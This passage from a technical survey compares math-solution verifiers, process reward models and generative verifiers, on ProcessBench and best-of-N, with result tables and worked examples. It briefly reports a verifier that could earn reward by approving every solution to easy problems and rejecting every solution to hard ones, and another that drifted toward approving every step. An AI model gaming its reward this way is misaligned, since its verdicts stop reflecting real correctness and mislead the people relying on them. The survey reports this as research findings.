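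The reward models helped less when a stronger solver, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, wrote the solutions. Voting scored 70.2%, RM-72B 70.8% and PRM-72B 70.7%, with a ceiling of 77.5%. PRM-7B scored 69.9%, slightly worse than voting.

### Sixty-four solutions, step-by-step search and judges

The paper's appendix repeats the test on six benchmarks, with 64 solutions per problem from the 7B solver. Voting scored 56.3%, PRM-7B 56.1%, PRM-72B 59.2% and RM-72B 60.5%. The ceiling was 76.3%, so RM-72B, the best verifier, closed only about a fifth of the 20-point gap between voting and the ceiling.

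The outcome model's apparent advantage with more solutions depends on a single small benchmark, AIME 2024, where RM-72B (the outcome model) got 11 of 30 problems right and PRM-72B got 7. Averaged over the other five benchmarks, PRM-72B was ahead by about a point. On MATH-500, the outcome model got 82.0%, below both voting (84.2%) and PRM-72B (87.8%). The outcome model's low score there may be the same decline with larger samples that Cobbe and colleagues saw.

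A process model can also score unfinished solutions, so it could guide the solver during writing. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the general model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the solver. The solver proposed eight versions of the next step, the process model picked one, and the solver continued from there. With PRM-72B as the guide, this greedy search scored 66.6% on the original seven benchmarks, compared with 66.5% when the same solver finished eight solutions and RM-72B chose one.

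The team's explanation is that the best-looking step may not lead to the right answer, and a greedy search can't go back. The team suggests that a value model, which predicts eventual success, may suit search better. If so, Monte Carlo labels could be useful for search, even though models trained on them are poor at finding errors.

The appendix also reports tests of LLM-as-a-judge on the eight solutions from the 7B math solver. In one version, the judge marks every step right or wrong, and the solution with the largest share of steps marked right wins. In the other, the judge compares solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, which takes seven comparisons.

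| Judge | Step marks | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 65.5 | 66.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 65.3 | 67.6 |

QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen model that reasons at length, matched PRM-7B in the tournament. With step marks, neither judge beat voting (66.2), but the selection rule may be part of the reason. A ten-step solution with one fatal mistake still has 90% of its steps correct, so it can beat a sound five-step solution in which the judge wrongly objects to one step. Still, the tournament isn't always better than step marks. On solutions from the 72B solver, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct got 67.7% with the tournament and 69.0% with step marks.

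### Finding the first wrong step

On ProcessBench the models are much further apart. The table shows F1 scores, with three general models prompted as judges for comparison.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-72B | 43.5 | 47.2 | 37.6 | 27.4 | 38.9 |
| PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
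| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

PRM-7B outscored GPT-4o and every open model the team tried as a judge. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, scored highest. It beat PRM-72B by 5.9 points on grade-school problems and 12.9 on OlympiadBench, so reasoning before the verdict seems to help most when the mathematics is hard.

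The larger process model isn't better than PRM-7B in every respect. On Omni-MATH, it found more of the errors (64.8% against 55.2%) but accepted fewer of the flawless solutions (78.8% against 83.0%). The same trade-off appears on MATH and OlympiadBench.

The outcome model, RM-72B, scored 38.9. It gives one score per solution, so the team split each N-step solution into N separate inputs to get a score for each step. But the model had trained only on complete solutions, and its scores have no natural threshold. It judged only 46.1% of the error-free solutions on GSM8K to be correct, although it was the best of the three Qwen models at choosing answers there. The low score shows that you can't use this model to locate errors, but it may still have learned something about them. It did better than several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, which averaged 31.5.

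### Why do the two tests disagree?

Best-of-N gives full credit to right answers reached by bad reasoning. To see how common these are, Zhang and colleagues took solutions with right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and checked the reasoning by hand. They found errors in 5.1% of these solutions on GSM8K, 11.9% on MATH, 27.4% on OlympiadBench and 43.4% on Omni-MATH.

Suppose only one of eight solutions to a hard problem reaches the right answer, and it does so through an invalid step. A PRM that detects the invalid step gives that solution 0.1 and picks one with a wrong answer and a subtler error, which it scored at 0.6. A PRM that misses the invalid step gives the first solution 0.8 and picks it. Best-of-8 counts the PRM that missed the invalid step as right and the one that detected it as wrong.

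ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each of five PRMs located the error, with the number of cases in each column heading. The published average gives each benchmark equal weight, while the last column, calculated from the others, weights every case equally.

| PRM | GSM8K (7) | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | Published average | All 521 |
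|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM-72B | 28.6 | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 58.1 | 65.6 |
| PRM-7B | 42.9 | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM with PRM800K labels | 42.9 | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 33.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 57.1 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 16.5 |
| Qwen's 7B PRM with *Math-Shepherd* data | 0.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The weighting matters a lot because GSM8K has only seven cases. Skywork-PRM-7B located four of those seven errors, which raised its published average to 27.8 even though it found only about one error in six overall. The seven cases also hide most of PRM-72B's advantage over PRM-7B, which is about ten points when every case counts equally. Even so, PRM-72B failed to locate the error in a third of these solutions.

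Zhang and colleagues found a similar conflict between the two tests when they compared sources of step labels. On best-of-8, the model trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9, the one trained on judge labels 65.3 and the one trained on human labels 64.9, which is the reverse of their ranking on ProcessBench. They conclude that tolerating lucky solutions inflates a model's best-of-8 score.

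The tolerance is real, but the reversed order is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three scores are below the voting score and within one point of each other. The figures in the published version of the paper show that the order also depends on how the step scores are combined.

| Labels | Product | Minimum | Last step | Right answer, wrong step: errors located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 65.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 | 22.2 |
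| Judge (Qwen data) | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 | 26.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 38.2 |

When a solution is scored by its lowest step score, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels ranks last and the other two tie. Tolerating flawed steps isn't enough to make a PRM good at selecting solutions. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located only 3.8% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, yet it scored just 64.3 on best-of-8 when step scores were multiplied together.

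### Process models that act as outcome models

The Monte Carlo PRM did best when the team used only its last score, which in effect makes it an outcome model. Zhang and colleagues think many PRMs have shifted toward working as outcome models because their developers tuned them for best-of-N.

Their evidence is which step gets the lowest score. Whether step scores are combined by product or by minimum, the lowest one has the most influence on whether a solution gets picked. If it usually falls on the final step, where the answer is, the PRM is mostly judging the answer. The final step had the lowest score in 54.6% of solutions for EurusPRM-Stage1, 44.5% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and 42.2% for Skywork-PRM-7B. For PRM-7B and PRM-72B, the figures were 17.5% and 18.0%.

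One would expect this from Monte Carlo labels. In the octagon example, the success rate reached zero only at the final step. A PRM that has learned such labels well will often give its lowest score to the final step.

But a low percentage doesn't show that a PRM checks the steps. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B (9.1%) and Qwen's PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data (9.8%) have the lowest percentages in the comparison, yet they are among the worst at finding errors. The PRM trained on human labels had 26.8%, higher than either released Qwen model, although its labels never depended on final answers. The team also didn't train the same PRM with and without tuning for best-of-N, so the suggested cause remains a guess.

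### Auditing the rule that combines the scores

Qwen's published results use the product of the step scores, which favours short solutions. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether this bias matters when a solution leaves out a step. The main alternative was the geometric mean, $(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}$, which corrects for the number of steps $T$.

A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 has a product of 0.45 and a geometric mean of 0.82. If someone deletes the third step and the other scores stay the same, the product rises to 0.65 (43% higher), but the geometric mean rises only to 0.87 (5% higher). In practice the other scores may fall, because the PRM is now scoring a solution with a gap in it, so the effect has to be measured.

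Zheng took 32 solutions per problem from QwQ-32B-Preview and replaced one with a copy of another that had a step deleted. The PRM scored the copy afresh, and Zheng recorded whether the chosen solution changed. In all 14 combinations of seven scoring models and two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, the choice changed more often with the product of the step scores than with their geometric mean. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points.

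For Qwen's models the effect was small. The counts below exclude cases where the replacement itself removed the solution that either rule had chosen. With PRM-7B, the product switched on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems and the geometric mean on 7. On MATH-500, the product switched on 17 of 302 and the geometric mean on 11. Exact tests gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, so chance could explain either difference. In a pilot with PRM-72B on 143 GSM8K problems, the product switched on 13 and the geometric mean on 8, which is also inconclusive.

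The untouched pools are more informative about everyday use. With PRM-7B's scores, the product and the geometric mean chose different solutions on 121 of 500 GSM8K problems and 216 of 500 MATH-500 problems. But both got 447 answers right on GSM8K, and on MATH-500 the product got 372 and the geometric mean 369. Comparing accuracy alone can therefore miss how often two rules choose different solutions.

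It is less clear whether that disagreement matters. In 374 of a separate set of 420 comparisons from untouched pools, most readers had no preference between the two solutions. Zheng's audit gives someone who only wants the right answer no strong reason to stop using the product with Qwen's PRMs.

### What has overtaken these models?

PRM-7B is still a common baseline. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) uses it as the main comparison and calls it state of the art. PRM-72B also scores surprisingly well on ProcessBench compared with newer specialised PRMs. The average F1 scores in the table come from several papers, so differences of a point or two may be due to different prompts or thresholds.

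| Verifier | How it gives a verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Written, general model | 87.9 |
| PRM-72B | Number | 78.3 |
| ActPRM-X (7B) | Number | 76.0 |
| GPRM-14B | Written, trained verifier | 75.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | Written, trained verifier | 74.3 |
| PRM-7B | Number | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with steering | Written, general model | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Written, general model | 71.6 |

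The ActPRM-X score comes from a survey, *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026). ActPRM-X's developers made it by training PRM-7B further. GenPRM-7B outperforms PRM-72B when it can use more computing power for each check.

In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that reads the later steps of a solution as well as the earlier ones before it judges a step. They report that it beats strong baselines, but their ProcessBench table omits Qwen's two released PRMs, and PRM-72B scores 78.3, higher than their best model's 75.8.

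However, that lead comes almost entirely from easy problems. PRM-72B scored 87.3 on GSM8K against 74.7 for GPRM-14B, but GPRM-14B, with a fifth as many parameters, led 75.3 to 71.1 on Omni-MATH. GSM8K has only 400 of the 3,400 cases, according to *NCV* (2025), but counts for a quarter of the average. Weighting the four F1 scores by the number of cases shrinks the gap from 2.5 points to 0.7.

General models are catching up without being trained as verifiers. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, prompted Qwen3-8B to check solutions and got 65.9 with a standard prompt and 69.9 with a stricter one. Adjusting the model's hidden states to control its strictness raised the score to 72.3, close to PRM-7B's. They argue that specialised verifiers go out of date quickly because models that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at checking them,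 and new general models come out every few months.

Larger general models have already passed PRM-72B. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, retested it on ProcessBench alongside several of them, with the usual requirement to name the exact first error. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was right on 84.7% of the solutions, Qwen3-Max-Preview on 84.4% and PRM-72B on 76.7%. (These are plain accuracies after a vote over eight attempts, so they aren't comparable with the F1 scores above.)

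Wu and colleagues also consider ProcessBench nearly saturated as a test of whether a solution contains any error, because the best models now get that right about 96% of the time. Its solutions come from models that didn't reason at length, and the mistakes in them tend to be elementary. On a new set of solutions from stronger models, PRM-72B's accuracy at identifying the exact error fell to 55.1%, and gpt-oss-120b did little better at 57.9%. The team's own 32B verifier reached 71.9%, though it had the advantage of training on data collected in the same way.

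The drop is steepest on recent olympiad problems. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, most of them to problems without a short final answer. On the same task of finding the first error, PRM-72B's F1 fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and PRM-7B scored 32.5. GPT-5 scored 69.7 and gpt-oss-120b 60.6. Qwen3-14B, a general model with a fifth of PRM-72B's parameters, also scored 37.3.

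## How does a generative verifier reach its verdict?

The general models that overtook PRM-72B on recent olympiad problems write a check before giving a verdict. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained much smaller models to do the same. One version of their verifier, GenRM, answers with one word, and the other writes a check first. Comparing the two shows what the written check adds.

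### From one word to a written check

The bare version reads a problem $x$ and a solution $y$, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", written $I$ below. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes" as the next token:

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I).$$

Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. Because the model doesn't write out a check of the solution, this version is a discriminative verifier that kept its language modelling head, much like Lightman and colleagues' PRM. It performed about as well as a standard discriminative verifier, or slightly better, so predicting a word instead of a numerical score gains little.

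In the fuller version, the prompt $I_{\text{CoT}}$ is "Let's verify step by step." The model writes a verification chain of thought $v$, and only then comes the yes-or-no question:

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the model samples the chain at random, so a second check of the same solution can give a different score. To even this out, Zhang and colleagues sample $K$ chains and average:

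$$r_K(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v^{(i)}, I).$$

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities and doesn't count votes. Their default is 32 chains.

### The streaming subscription problem

In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10 a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. The pair therefore costs $16, streaming costs $26 in total, and he saves $34. The solution being checked uses $10 as the full price of the pair instead of the price of each service, so it discounts the pair to $8 and gives 42 as the answer.

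The discriminative verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM's written check accepts the prices of cable and Netflix, then recalculates the third step, adding $10 and $10 to get $20 and taking 80% of that to get $16. It marks the step incorrect, carries the correction through to $34 and ends with "No". GenRM's average score over 32 chains was 0.0015.

The solution reads smoothly, and its arithmetic is right for the numbers it uses. A discriminative verifier has to detect the missing word in a single pass, while a generative verifier can write down the correct price and use it when generating the rest of the check.

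This is a selected example. In all 15 checks printed in the paper's appendix, the discriminative verifier's score is on the wrong side of 0.5, so they illustrate how writing out the reasoning can help but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

A generative verifier can reach the right verdict through a poor check. In one problem, John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim 20 years ago, so John was 8, Jim was 4, and Jim is now 24. The solution answers 44. GenRM's check accepts the first five steps, including the false equation $2x - 20 = 28$, and finds fault only with the last. It still rejects the solution because it solves the problem itself and gets 24. So a generative verifier may partly be solving the problem again and comparing answers, which helps only on problems it can solve.

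### Where do the training chains come from?

An answer key shows whether a solution is right or wrong, but it doesn't include written checks for a verifier to learn from. For GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Pro, the Google model that also wrote the solutions, write the checks. Keeping only checks whose verdicts match the key is an imperfect filter, because there are only two possible verdicts and a guessed verdict will match half the time.

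Errors are easier to find with a correct version alongside, so the researchers also showed Gemini a reference solution, another model-written solution that reached the right answer. They then kept only the chains whose verdict matched the automatic marking, and removed the reference before training so that GenRM learned to work without one. They also kept chains only for solutions where more than half of the checks agreed with the automatic marking. This removes some solutions that the program had marked incorrectly and some that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

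Using reference solutions clearly improved the trained verifier, and so did training on several chains per solution. (GenRM's training data also includes correct solutions to imitate, a form of joint training that helped as well.)

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used a stricter filter for their verifier, ThinkPRM. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, and kept a reasoning chain only if it followed the required format, had no more than 4,096 tokens, and matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 chains, which contain 7,474 step verdicts of "correct" and 625 of "incorrect". Training the largest model on these chains took 4.5 hours on one GPU.

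ThinkPRM writes a single chain of thought covering all the steps of a solution. The developers then append "Is the solution correct?" and score the solution as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

ThinkPRM used about 8,000 step labels, compared with the 712,000 that the same team used for a discriminative PRM. This comparison slightly overstates ThinkPRM's advantage, because its starting models had already learned to reason at length, QwQ generated the text of the checks, and the filter also used human labels to reject other chains.

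The strict filter seems to matter. Khalifa and colleagues compared 65,000 chains filtered by step labels with 128,000 filtered only by whether the last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. A 1.5B verifier trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a solver on MATH-500. The looser filter can keep chains that reach the right verdict through wrong judgments of the steps.

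Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, worked without human step labels. Their verifier judges one step at a time. For each step it writes an analysis and then a short program to test the step. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text before the verdict. If $v_{1:t}$ are the written checks up to step $t$ and $f_{1:t}$ the program outputs, the score is

$$r_t = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y_{1:t}, v_{1:t}, f_{1:t}).$$

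Their labels start from Monte Carlo completions, but they ask how much a step changes the success rate. If $m_t$ is the share of completions after step $t$ that reach the right answer, the relative progress is

$$P_t = \frac{m_t}{m_{t-1}},$$

and the step counts as correct if $P_t$ is at least 0.8. In the octagon example, the wrong step "8 × 5 = 40", which had a hard label of "correct", cut the success rate from 0.875 to 0.25. Its relative progress is only 0.29, so this rule marks it wrong.

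With these labels, GenPRM-7B averaged 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered the score to 72.3, probably because a correct but routine step barely changes the success rate. Sampling noise will then often push the measured ratio slightly below 1, and the step is labeled incorrect.

The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote the analyses and programs. Zhao and colleagues discarded a solution if QwQ's verdict differed from the progress label on any step. This filter removed about 51% of the data and left 23,000 samples. It resembles Qwen's consensus filtering, but GenPRM also trains on QwQ's analyses and programs.

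Zhao and colleagues trained versions of the verifier that write different things before the verdict, to see which part of the check mattered. The table shows each version's average F1 on ProcessBench, with eight checks per step.

| Written before the verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Program, with its output | 69.6 |
| Analysis | 78.8 |
| Analysis and program, with its output | 80.5 |

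Most of the improvement comes from the written analysis. Running code adds another 1.7 points, which may not justify the extra complexity.

It is also possible to filter chains without any answer key. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times, took the majority verdict on each step, and kept one chain that matched the majority throughout. A verifier trained to write such checks averaged 65.7 on ProcessBench. Training on single, unfiltered checks gave 59.8. Training on checks written with the right answer in view gave 63.2. (A version that lists step verdicts without explaining them did slightly better than all of these, at 67.5.)

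They argue that seeing the answer anchors the checker on the outcome, so it approves flawed steps when the solution ends correctly. This doesn't contradict GenRM's results, because GenRM used full worked solutions as references and judged whole solutions, whereas the checker here saw only the final answer and had to judge steps.

### What does reinforcement learning add?

GenRM, ThinkPRM and GenPRM learn by imitating checks that another model wrote. With reinforcement learning, the verifier instead writes its own checks, and training makes those that end in a correct verdict more likely. This requires labels for the verdicts but no example checks.

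In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) at ByteDance trained a reasoning model this way to judge whether a solution's final answer is correct. The verifier received a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. They sampled 16 solutions per training problem and dropped problems where all 16 were right or all 16 were wrong. On those problems, the verifier could get the reward by recognizing how hard the problem was, then approving every solution to an easy problem and rejecting every solution to a hard one. Leaving these problems in made the verifier noticeably worse.

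During training, Heimdall's accuracy in checking solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and its checks grew longer. Shi and Jin also used AIME 2024 to pick the best version of the model, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. With many checks per solution, Heimdall reached about 97.5% on the 2024 problems and 96.0% on the 2025 ones.

The trained verifier checks solutions in two ways. It tests whether each step follows (forward checking) and whether a conclusion fits known facts (backward checking). For the octagon, a forward check would test whether 8 × 5 counts each diagonal once. A backward check could apply the same method to a square, where it gives 4 × 1 = 4 diagonals. A square has 2, so the method must be wrong, even if the verifier hasn't located the error.

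Rewarding only the verdict has the same weakness as filtering by verdict, because a bad check that happens to end correctly still earns the reward. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by rewarding a verdict on each step. Its verifier receives the problem, the solution so far and one new piece of reasoning. It writes an analysis, then "Positive" or "Negative", and earns a reward of 1 if this verdict matches the step's label. The labels come from 16 completions per step, and one of the labelling rules compares success rates before and after the step, as GenPRM does.

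They also changed how solutions are divided into steps. Splitting at blank lines often separates an equation from the sentence introducing it, which leaves fragments that are hard to judge, so they trained the solver to divide its own solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the 1.5B solver, with no loss of accuracy, and fewer steps meant fewer completions to generate.

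The experiments separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of writing. The results are average F1 scores on ProcessBench, all obtained with labels based on comparing success before and after a step.

| Training method | Writes a check? | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | No | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Imitation of filtered checks | Yes | 23.1 | not given |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 34.3 | 47.9 |
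| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 36.2 | 60.5 |

Nearly all of the small model's gain comes from reinforcement learning, and writing out a check adds only 1.9 points. For the 7B model, each contributes about 12 points. A written check seems to help more when the model is good enough at mathematics to write a useful one. When a paper compares a generative verifier trained by reinforcement learning with an ordinary discriminative one, writing may therefore explain only half of the difference.

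ThinkPRM and GenPRM both learned by imitation and did well, starting from models that could already reason at length. Imitation did poorly in StepWiser, which started from ordinary instruction-tuned models. Reinforcement learning may matter most for a model that hasn't yet learned to check anything.

This training method is easier to disrupt, however, and takes more computation. In one run, 56.5% of the training labels were "correct" instead of 50%, and the 7B verifier's score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. Xiong and colleagues found that the verifier drifted towards approving every step, so they discard surplus examples until the two labels are equally common. Early runs also stalled after about 200 updates, because the method compares four checks of the same step and can't improve the verifier when all four give the same verdict. Xiong and colleagues changed the training settings to keep the checks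 more varied. For the 7B model, labelling took about 14 days on eight GPUs and training took another five.

### More checks or longer ones?

A discriminative verifier does a fixed amount of computation per solution. With a generative verifier, the user can increase that amount, either by sampling several checks in parallel or by making one check longer.

The benefit of parallel checks varies a lot. The table shows average F1 on ProcessBench with one check and with eight. For StepWiser, it shows results for the labelling rule that gave the best score.

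| Verifier | One check | Eight checks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 57.3 | 63.4 | 6.1 |
| GenPRM-7B | 75.2 | 80.5 | 5.3 |
| GenPRM-32B | 77.6 | 82.6 | 5.0 |
| StepWiser-7B | 61.9 | 64.1 | 2.2 |

Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting helps StepWiser less because each verdict has only two possible values, whereas wrong answers to a mathematics problem vary widely. That can't be the whole explanation, since GenPRM's verdicts also have two values. StepWiser's checks may also be too similar, since its developers had trouble keeping them varied.

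Parallel checks remove only the errors that differ from one check to the next. Heimdall's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 94.5% to 97.5% with 64 checks per solution. If each check were independent and 94.5% likely to be right, a majority vote of three would be right 99.1% of the time. Many of Heimdall's errors must therefore recur in most checks of the same solution. Shi and Jin call the remaining errors a bias in the model that more computing won't remove. Some come from problems that need spatial reasoning, a known weakness of the model they started from. Some also occur on easier problems. Heimdall misjudged 17 of the 64 solutions to a problem that the solver got right 67% of the time.

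Repeated checks also need a sensible rule for choosing an answer. Shi and Jin's rule, Pessimistic Verification, penalizes answers with little evidence behind them. Suppose there are $N$ solutions with $M$ checks each, and $N_a$ of the solutions end in answer $a$. If $\bar r_a$ is the share of checks that approve those solutions, the answer's score is

$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln(NM)}{N_a M + 1},$$

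with $\alpha = 0.1$ in their tests. Take 64 solutions with one check each. An answer that occurs once and passes its check scores 0.79. An answer that occurs 30 times and passes 27 checks scores 0.89 and wins. With 64 checks per solution, the penalty on the lone answer shrinks to about 0.01, so a rare answer can win if it keeps passing. This guards against the single lucky score that can mislead best-of-N.

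The effect of longer checks is harder to assess. Heimdall's checks grew longer as its accuracy rose during training, but the model was also learning, so the trend doesn't show that length caused the improvement. Khalifa and colleagues tested length more directly by making ThinkPRM continue after it had finished. They added "Let me double check", then "Let's verify again", then "Did I miss something?" They varied the wording because repeating one phrase made the model repeat its previous check.

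On 200 Omni-MATH problems, ThinkPRM improved with longer checks, while the same model without verifier training got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, running several separate checks worked about as well as running one longer check, and slightly better in some cases. Rahman and colleagues found a clearer difference when making training data. Of the methods they tried, having the checker criticize and revise its own check helped least, and voting on each step across 16 separate checks helped most.

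Separate checks look like the better default because they can run at the same time and a mistake in one doesn't carry over into the others.

### Looping and missing verdicts

A generative verifier may never reach a verdict, unlike a discriminative one, which always returns a number. When Khalifa and colleagues prompted reasoning models to act as judges without training them, the models sometimes ignored the required format, solved the problem from scratch without judging the solution, ran out of tokens while trying one approach after another, or got stuck repeating a sentence. Most of the 14B model's accurate checks were under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones were between 7,000 and 8,000, close to the limit.

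Training on the 1,000 filtered chains mostly fixed this problem in three of the four models. The table shows the percentage of outputs without a usable verdict. The R1-Distill models are small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | OlympiadBench, before | After | Omni-MATH, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4 | 1.4 | 55.1 | 2.4 |
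| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 18.2 | 1.1 | 20.9 | 1.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.3 | 2.3 | 18.6 | 2.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

QwQ is the exception, even though it generated the training chains. Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only a small set of added weights, and expect full training to fix it. But the 14B model improved with the same kind of fine-tuning, so there may be another cause.

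Untrained judges are also very sensitive to the prompt. On Omni-MATH, QwQ's F1 was 36.6 when the prompt asked for a verdict on every step and 69.0 when it asked for the first wrong step. A low LLM-as-a-judge score may therefore be due to the prompt as much as the model.

### Scores near 0 and 1

A single written check rarely gives a middling score, because the model has usually written a firm conclusion before the yes-or-no question, making its answer nearly certain. If the check has just called step 3 incorrect, "Yes" gets almost no probability, even if that judgment was doubtful. Solutions are also hard to rank because many get nearly the same score, close to 1.

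The verifier's uncertainty shows up as disagreement between repeated checks of the same solution. In one MATH example, GenRM gave a wrong solution an average score of 0.438, which is what 32 checks would give if 14 ended in a confident "Yes" and 18 in a confident "No". Averaging therefore gives a usable score but uses many more tokens than a single check.

Khalifa and colleagues list the bunching as an unsolved limitation of ThinkPRM and attribute it partly to the use of word probabilities as scores. Discriminative verifiers can be overconfident too, as the 0.999 for Tim's subscriptions shows, but they give exactly the same number when they read a solution again.

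### Early mistakes that spread

A generative verifier bases each part of its check partly on what it has already written, so one wrong judgment can affect later ones. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM marks a step incorrect, it is more likely to mark the following steps incorrect. They call this step label interference.

One of GenRM's printed checks has a clear case. The problem asks for $\sqrt{53}$ in simplest form, and the solution writes

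$$\sqrt{53} = \sqrt{49+4} = \sqrt{49}+\sqrt{4} = 7+2 = 9.$$

The first equality is true and the second is false. The check rejects the first on the grounds that 53 can't be simplified. It rejects the second and third steps only because it had marked the first incorrect, and never mentions the real error. Its verdict on the whole solution is right, but it would get no credit on a test like ProcessBench because it names the wrong step.

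Averaging helps if other checks judge the first step correctly. None of these teams reports a training method that removes the problem, but the design of the verifier can limit it. GenPRM's input includes its earlier checks when it judges a new step, so an earlier mistake can still influence the new verdict. StepWiser starts a new check for each chunk, and its input includes the earlier reasoning but not its own verdicts on it, so a false alarm on one chunk can't directly affect the next. But it has to reprocess the problem and the solution so far for every chunk.

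## Which is more accurate on the same solutions?

On mathematics, a generative verifier, which writes out a check, usually judges solutions more accurately than a discriminative verifier of the same size. Its lead ranges from under one point to about 20, depending largely on how much training data the discriminative verifier had. Across other subjects, the broadest controlled comparison found a clear lead only for generative verifiers that judge whole solutions. None of these comparisons account for compute, so a generative verifier may write 32 checks of a solution that the discriminative verifier reads once.

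### GenRM on familiar and harder problems

GenRM's best-known result is a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K. The 73% is how often the solver, Gemini 1.0 Pro, gets the right answer in one attempt, not the score with a discriminative verifier. Most of the rise could therefore come from using any decent verifier to choose among 16 solutions.

Zhang and colleagues trained a discriminative verifier from the same Gemma models and tried many training settings to make it a strong baseline. Their charts show GenRM ahead of it on both GSM8K and MATH. The table gives their exact figures for the mathematics subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, as the percentage of questions answered correctly. For this test, both verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems.

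| Answer chosen by | Elementary mathematics | High-school mathematics | College mathematics | Abstract algebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, one attempt | 80.1 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 37.9 |
| Discriminative verifier | 90.6 | 74.8 | 53.0 | 50.0 |
| GenRM | 91.1 | 76.1 | 56.1 | 53.5 |
| GenRM's lead | 0.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement in algebra from 37.9% to 53.5%, but the discriminative verifier also achieved 12.1 of those 15.6 points. GenRM's lead grows with difficulty, which would be expected if writing out the reasoning helps most when an error is hard to see. But MMLU has only 100 test questions in each of the two hardest subjects, so the largest leads amount to three or four questions.

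The evidence from MATH is stronger. GenRM, again trained only on GSM8K, raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6% when choosing among 32 solutions, and it beat the discriminative verifier at every difficulty level. It needed only about five solutions per problem to match the discriminative verifier's accuracy with 32, although it checked each solution 32 times.

Most of GenRM's lead over the discriminative verifier must come from the check it writes before its verdict. GenRM also gives its verdict as a word and was trained to write correct solutions, but the version that outputs only the verdict has both of these features and barely beats the discriminative verifier, if at all.

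Some of that benefit may come from training GenRM on checks written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model than Gemma. The discriminative verifier learned only from right-or-wrong labels. Still, GenRM chose better answers than Gemini itself did when prompted as a judge.

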